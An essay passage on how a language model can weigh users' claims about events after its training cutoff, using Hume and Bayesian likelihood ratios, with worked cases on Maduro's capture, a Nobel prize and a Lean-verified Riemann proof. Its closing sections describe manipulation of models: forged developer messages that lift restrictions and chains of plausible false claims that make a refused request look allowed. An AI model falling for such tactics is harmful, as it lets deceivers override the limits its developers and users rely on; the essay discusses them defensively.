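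We shouldn't take the extension too far, because if nobody could reason from one set of circumstances to another, a model couldn't even expect Paris to still be the capital of France. Like the prince, a model can reason by analogy from past cases. Foreign soldiers have seldom seized a president, so the model has good reason to give the raid a low prior probability. It would be a mistake to count the fact that it has no memory of the raid as a further reason.

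A lack of reports about the preparations for an event can still be evidence that it didn't happen. If a user says that a bridge between Sicily and the Italian mainland opened two months after the cutoff, the model's training data should contain reports of years of construction. The lack of earlier reports would not be evidence against a raid that soldiers planned in secret.

For events before the cutoff, the missing memory is evidence too. If there is a probability c that the model would have learned of an event that happened, the likelihood ratio of its having no trace of the event is 1 − c. Suppose that other evidence has brought a claim about some major event to even odds. With made-up but plausible values of c, the missing memory changes those odds as follows:

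| Claimed date of the event | Chance the model would have learned of it | Likelihood ratio of the missing memory | Probability of the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five years before the cutoff | 99.9% | 1/1,000 | 0.1% |
| One year before | 90% | 1/10 | 9% |
| The last month before | 30% | 7/10 | 41% |
| After the cutoff | 0% | 1 | 50% |

A model that is told American soldiers captured Maduro in 2015 should say that they didn't, because it would probably have read about it if they had. This reason for denying a report gradually weakens for events closer to the model's training cutoff, because training text is thin for the last months. It is also weaker for small events, since a model may never have read about a village election even if it took place ten years before the cutoff.

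Anthropic's system prompt for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September 2026, takes nearly this position. When an event may have happened after the cutoff, Claude "often can't know either way and says so". It "neither confirms nor denies" later claims that it can't check by searching. Claude should answer as a well-informed person from June 2026 would if talking to someone from the current date. Anthropic has used this comparison since at least July 2024, the date of a version in its *Claude Opus 3 系统提示* (2024), a Chinese-language page of prompts for an older model. The comparison is sensible because someone returning from a year at sea would not tell people at home that they were wrong about who is prime minister.

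### How a model differs from the king of Siam

The king had never been to Holland and had no particular reason to think that cold affected water. A model that is given the date, by contrast, knows which circumstance has changed. Even without the date, it can infer that some time has passed, because people normally use a model only after its training ends.

An out-of-date model can also infer that it has probably missed something startling. Suppose 1,000 startling things might happen in a year, each with a 1 in 500 chance and independent of the others. The probability that at least one happens is 1 − (499/500)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 86 per cent. A model whose cutoff was a year ago should therefore doubt each of these things separately but expect that at least one has happened, which makes it unreasonable to deny every startling claim as a policy.

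The model also has different evidence from the king's to weigh against a report. The king had seen and drunk liquid water all his life, while almost everything in a model's picture of the world came from other people's reports. So when a model rejects a newspaper article because of its training, it is preferring older testimony to newer. Price's rule of discounting any experience learned from others would leave a model with hardly any evidence, and it is too strict here as well, because some of the older testimony is very good. But if a model learned who governed Venezuela in 2024 partly from newspapers, it needs a reason to distrust the same newspapers in 2026. Their disagreement with the older articles isn't a reason, because both can be right about their own dates.

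Annet's advice to go and look is also much easier for a model to follow than it was for the king. A search takes seconds, so a model that can search has little reason to judge a surprising claim without searching first. However, a search usually turns up more testimony, which makes it more like questioning a second Dutchman than seeing the ice for oneself.

The last difference makes the model's position worse. An ambassador who wanted to fool the king had to guess what the king would believe. Developers publish their models' cutoffs, so a user who wants to deceive a model will naturally lie about something after that date, which the model can't check from memory. Hume noticed that a story everyone rejects where it started "shall pass for certain at a thousand miles distance". A lie about events a few months after the cutoff may be believed just as easily, at least if the model can't search.

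Such a user is like a witness to Laplace's lottery who has a stake in the number he announces. If he would make the claim just as readily whether or not it was true, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the model should stay at its prior. Most people who mention recent events have no such stake. Although a model usually can't tell who is asking, it can see what the user would gain if it believed the claim.

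### Three kinds of report

How much evidence a model needs to believe a report depends mostly on what the report is about. The groups below adapt Hume's distinction between marvels and miracles to cases where time has passed, and some reports will fall between groups.

A model should expect that many ordinary changes, such as elections, deaths, new prices, new products and prizes, have happened since its cutoff. One casual mention is usually enough reason to believe that one has. A particular name may be improbable beforehand, but a mistaken speaker would be unlikely to come up with that name, so the report resembles Laplace's lottery more than his urn.

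María Corina Machado's Nobel Peace Prize belongs in this group. When ChatGPT told Earp that the *New York Times* had got it wrong, he reflected that the paper sometimes gets basic things wrong, for example in its science reporting, but would hardly get this wrong. He was asking how likely that particular false report was, which is the comparison in Millican's repaired maxim. Suppose a model puts the chance that Machado has won since its cutoff at 1 in 50. Suppose also that an article about her would mention a Nobel one time in ten if she had won and one time in 10,000 if she had not. The passage Earp pasted in then raises the probability that she won to about 95 per cent. If one user in a thousand would invent such a passage, the probability falls to about 65 per cent, which still gives no support to ChatGPT's statement that the newspaper was "factually wrong".

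The second group consists of rare or unprecedented events that break no law of nature, such as the seizure of a president or the solution of a famous problem. Their prior probability is low enough that the model should remain in doubt if only an unknown user mentions one. It needs at least one good source independent of the user, and preferably several independent of one another. A hundred newspapers that carry the same agency story count as roughly one source.

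A report that contradicts a law of nature is different, because the passing of time doesn't make it likelier. Presidents change, but as far as anyone knows, energy has been conserved in every year on record. If a user says that an engineer built a perpetual motion machine in August, the model's training cutoff is no reason to hesitate to doubt it, and the model should say that fraud or error is far more likely. Hume would accept such a report only on testimony as extensive as in his example of the eight days of darkness. A weaker report is often credible. Three laboratories may well have published measurements that seem to conflict with the conservation of energy, and a model can believe that they did while expecting someone to find a fault in the equipment.

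The standard is even stricter in mathematics. If a user says that someone has found the largest prime number, the model should not believe it, however many people vouch for it, because Euclid proved that there is no largest prime and the model can follow the proof itself. Mathematicians do sometimes accept a faulty proof, usually of something more complicated, so a claim that contradicts a proved theorem should come with either a specific error in the old proof or a counterexample that the hearer can check.

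A model can easily put a report in the wrong group. A report that someone has solved an open problem contradicts no theorem, even if the model has read ten thousand times that nobody has solved it. Those statements were true when people wrote them.

### The Maduro question in numbers

The answers *Wired* got can be compared with a rough calculation. Its numbers are assumed rather than measured, and only show how the parts fit together.

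Suppose that a model with a cutoff of September 2024 gives a probability of 1 in 2,000 to US forces having captured Maduro by January 2026. A user then asks a question that takes the capture for granted. Such a question is a kind of report, because people ask about real events more often than about imaginary ones. Suppose it makes up 1 in 200 of the questions that the model receives if the capture has happened, and 1 in 100,000 if it has not, since some people repeat rumours or like to test chatbots. The likelihood ratio is 500:

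1/1,999 × 500 = 500/1,999, or about 1 to 4

The probability is now about 20 per cent. The model then searches and finds a report from a source that is independent of the user and 50 times likelier to carry the story if it is true:

500/1,999 × 50 = 25,000/1,999, or about 12.5 to 1

That is a probability of about 93 per cent. The second multiplication would be wrong if the user had asked because he had read that same report, since his question would then add no further evidence. But a careful news organisation's report of a president's capture might well have a likelihood ratio much higher than 50.

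The result also depends on the prior:

| Prior probability of the capture | After the question | After the independent source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.5% | 20% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 71% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 20% | 93% |
| 1 in 200 | 72% | 99% |

To be 99 per cent sure after reading the question that there had been no capture, a model would need to have put the prior probability of a capture below about 1 in 50,000. That seems too low for something American forces had already done once, in Panama. To be 95 per cent sure that there had been a capture, it would need a prior of at least 1 in 27, which seems too high. The question alone therefore justified neither flat denial nor acceptance. A model that puts the probability of a capture at 20 per cent should say that it has no information about the period, and search if it can.

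A false denial also does more harm than the probability alone would suggest. The Tow Center's article in CJR points out that Perplexity's reply, though technically accurate, implied that someone had misled the user. It argues that confident answers like this may persuade people who have simply read the news that they have been manipulated. The king of Siam similarly went from doubting the ice to calling the ambassador a liar, but he said it only to the ambassador.

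A developer can supply an independent source in advance. According to the prompt that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 5 on 30 October 2026, the company released two new models on 9 June, suspended access on 12 June to comply with US export controls, and restored it on 1 July. Opus 5 has reliable knowledge only up to the end of May, so if a user asked why the government had made Anthropic withdraw its best models, the event would sound invented. The prompt therefore states that Claude "knows about them only from this notice" and should confirm the events if asked. Willison, who quotes the passage, thinks it is meant to keep Claude from giving incorrect answers.

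This seems a good way to handle a predictable failure. Anthropic was a party to the dispute, so its account might be biased, but it could hardly be wrong about whether it had switched off its own models. In the prompt, Anthropic also tells Claude to look for newer information when it can, since the notice will go out of date too. The notice covers only the events someone at the company thought to include.

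### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis

A harder case is a report that someone has proved the Riemann hypothesis. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that all the nontrivial zeros of a certain function lie on a single line. If he was right, the count of prime numbers stays as close as possible to its expected value. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. A model whose training ended before then learned from its training data that the problem is unsolved.

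The model has probably also read about many people who thought they had solved the Riemann Hypothesis. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that claimed proofs appear every year and that almost all are wrong. The number theory and physics archive lists many of them in *Proposed (dis)proofs of the Riemann Hypothesis*. One author posted a solution in June 2018, then a paper in September arguing that the hypothesis was undecidable. That same month Sir Michael Atiyah, one of the most eminent mathematicians then alive, presented a "simple proof" at a conference in Heidelberg, and most of his colleagues were sceptical.

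After 167 years without a proof, the rule that Bayes and Price used gives a starting estimate of 1 in 169, or about 0.6 per cent, for the chance of one in the next year. This is probably too low for 2026, because AI systems were producing hundreds of papers of new mathematics, which they had not done in the previous 167 years. Hume warns in his footnote against applying a past record to new conditions.

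But a better prior doesn't make the announcement by itself much more informative. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance in any year that someone announces a false proof. An announcement is then only about 1.1 times as likely if there is a real proof as if there isn't, so it raises a prior of 0.6 per cent to about 0.7 per cent. Even a prior of 1 in 20 would rise only to about 1 in 18.

Locke's marks don't help much either. Atiyah had plenty of skill and integrity. Alpöge is a serious number theorist too, but he works for the company whose product found the proof, so a suspicious hearer could say he had an interest in the result. His announcement differed from the earlier ones because he had written the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer tests every step, so other people could check it without trusting him.

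The words "proved in Lean" are not enough. In the Zulip Chat Archive, where Lean users discuss their work, someone who had earlier claimed to prove the hypothesis admits to having "rushed the first version out too early", then offers a rebuilt one that compiles cleanly. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, explains what else a reader must find out.

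One danger is that the computer has checked a proof of a different statement. Fermat's Last Theorem is about sums of powers of positive whole numbers. The post gives a Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Of 290 theorems OpenAI had released with Lean code, about 38 came with code that did not state the paper's main result. OpenAI had never claimed that this code did, but a reader who saw Lean code attached to a paper could easily have assumed so.

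In the case of the Riemann hypothesis, this danger was small. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had already described a formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library. Alpöge therefore didn't have to write the statement himself, and could not have adjusted it to fit what he was able to prove. The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct on four grounds:

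1. Experts had vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis.
2. Dozens of people had compiled the 17 million lines of code without errors.
3. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem in the code was exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

The last ground matters because the checkers, like other programs, have bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spike in the number of bugs people found in Lean's checkers in 2026, once AI models had become good at finding them. Some users wondered whether an AI that had to produce a proof might exploit a bug instead. Breitner had not seen one do so unless someone asked it to, but he set out to build con-leche, a checker with a proof that it can't accept a false theorem. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) adds that a second version exists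 in another language, Rust, because the software that runs each version is very unlikely to have the same fault.

Witnesses can share errors. Claude wrote the checker con-leche under Breitner's supervision and also found the Riemann proof, so a wary hearer might not count the two as independent. Con-leche and the official Lean kernel are also less independent of each other, because the kernel checked con-leche's own proof. But other people had written checkers such as nanoda, and those gave the same result. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that nanoda checked nearly 1.5 million definitions and theorems on computers at the University of Waterloo and found no errors. On 25 November Anthropic posted a shorter version of about 76,000 lines, which six checkers also accepted. Rubinstein published the scripts so that anyone could repeat the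 work.

Suppose that the communities would certify a false proof once in 100,000 times and would almost always certify a real one. The certificate then raises the probability from 0.7 per cent to about 99.8 per cent. Even with one false certificate in 10,000, the result is over 98 per cent, so the exact prior hardly matters. A model would then be mistaken to keep citing the long list of failed proofs, because people who announce a proof are wrong far more often than several independent checkers.

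A model still has to confirm that the certificate exists, because a user can invent a certificate as easily as a proof. With a search tool, it can find the communities' statement and the separate checks at Waterloo and MIT, but it may also find denials. Singal (2026), in *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman*, recounts how a supposed flaw in the proof began circulating on the day of the announcement. Accounts with hundreds of thousands of followers repeated it, and its author stood by it after the certification. A model that counted pages for and against might have concluded that experts were divided. It would do better to ask what evidence each page adds, since the people who repeated the objection, unlike those who certified the proof, had not checked the code.

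In this case a model might even be able to follow Annet's advice. The short Riemann proof went through all six checkers in five hours, and a model that can run programs on a suitable computer could repeat that without taking anyone's word for the result. Compiling millions of lines takes a powerful machine, and Xena's author ran out of memory on Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and needed a computer with 500 gigabytes of memory. A model without tools should say that it knows of no accepted proof before its cutoff, that most announcements fail, and that the user should find out whether independent checkers have accepted this one.

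### Whether this would make models credulous

The silence argument gives a model reason to stop denying unfamiliar events but not to start believing them, because a likelihood ratio of 1 leaves an event's probability unchanged. In the Maduro example, the model assigns the capture a probability of 20 per cent, which makes it unlikely but is too high to justify a flat denial.

The worry applies more strongly to a simple rule. Taken literally, a rule that Claude "neither confirms nor denies" any claim about the months after its cutoff would require it to stay neutral about the perpetual motion machine. Anthropic presumably didn't intend this, and the same prompt says only that Claude "often" can't know. But a model that answers "I can't confirm or deny that" in every case treats a new prime minister, a captured president and a broken law of physics as equally doubtful. Giving some idea of the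 odds would be more useful, as Millican's work on base rates suggests a hearer should. A model could say that a change of prime minister is quite plausible and that the machine almost certainly doesn't work.

Neutrality can also be a nuisance, since a user who wants help with a letter to the new prime minister doesn't need a discussion of training cutoffs. The model can write the letter on the assumption that the user is right, and mention the assumption if it matters. It doesn't have to believe him to do this, and little harm is done if he is mistaken. If he says instead that regulators have doubled the safe dose of a drug since the cutoff, the claim may be just as probable, but a mistake could kill someone. The model should not help calculate a dose until it has seen the new guidance. Hooper measures belief by what a person would pay to insure against being wrong, which accounts for this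 difference in risk better than a probability alone does.

### Users who insist

A more serious objection is that if a model admits its picture of the world is out of date, a persistent user may be able to talk it out of anything.

Being out of date gives a model reason to doubt the parts of its picture that could have changed since the cutoff, such as who holds an office, but no new reason to doubt the date of the French Revolution or the boiling point of water. A user who disputes either of those facts is contradicting a record that should contain the answer.

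Some of Anthropic's guidance follows this pattern for a different purpose. Claude may reproduce songs and poems first published before 1929, but it must rely on what it knows of a work's date, not on "the person's say-so". If a user says that a famous song of 1965 came out in 1925, every consideration counts against the claim: the song's release falls well within the training period, people have written a great deal about it, and the user gains something if Claude believes him.

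In the same prompt, Anthropic warns that users can add text to their messages and pass it off as Anthropic's, so Claude should treat such text with caution, especially if it encourages Claude to act against its values. Anthropic adds that it will never send a message that reduces Claude's restrictions. If that is true, a message in the company's name that lifts a restriction can't be genuine, and a model can reject it without knowing anything about recent events. The notice about the export controls had better credentials, because it was in the system prompt, where users can't normally write.

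Repetition deserves little weight. A user who says ten times that Maduro is in New York is still one witness, and he would probably keep insisting whether he was right, mistaken or lying. Hume counted "too violent asseverations" among the signs of a doubtful witness. Earp's case differs because each of his replies brought new evidence. A model should revise its view in response to new evidence. ChatGPT failed to do so, which shows that sticking to its first answer does not protect a model from error.

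A patient deceiver could instead build up a false picture from ordinary claims, such as a new law, then a new agency, then a ruling by that agency, until a request the model would normally refuse seems to be allowed. Each claim is plausible, but the request depends on all of them being true. If there are five claims and each has a 90 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is about 59 per cent. It should be lower still if the story leads to exactly what the user wanted, because a person inventing a story would make sure that it did.

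This will not catch every liar, and it will sometimes frustrate an honest user whose country really has passed an odd law. Without search, a model can't always tell the two apart, just as the king could not tell a truthful ambassador from an equally sober fraud. It can at least identify the claim it can't check and the evidence that would settle it.
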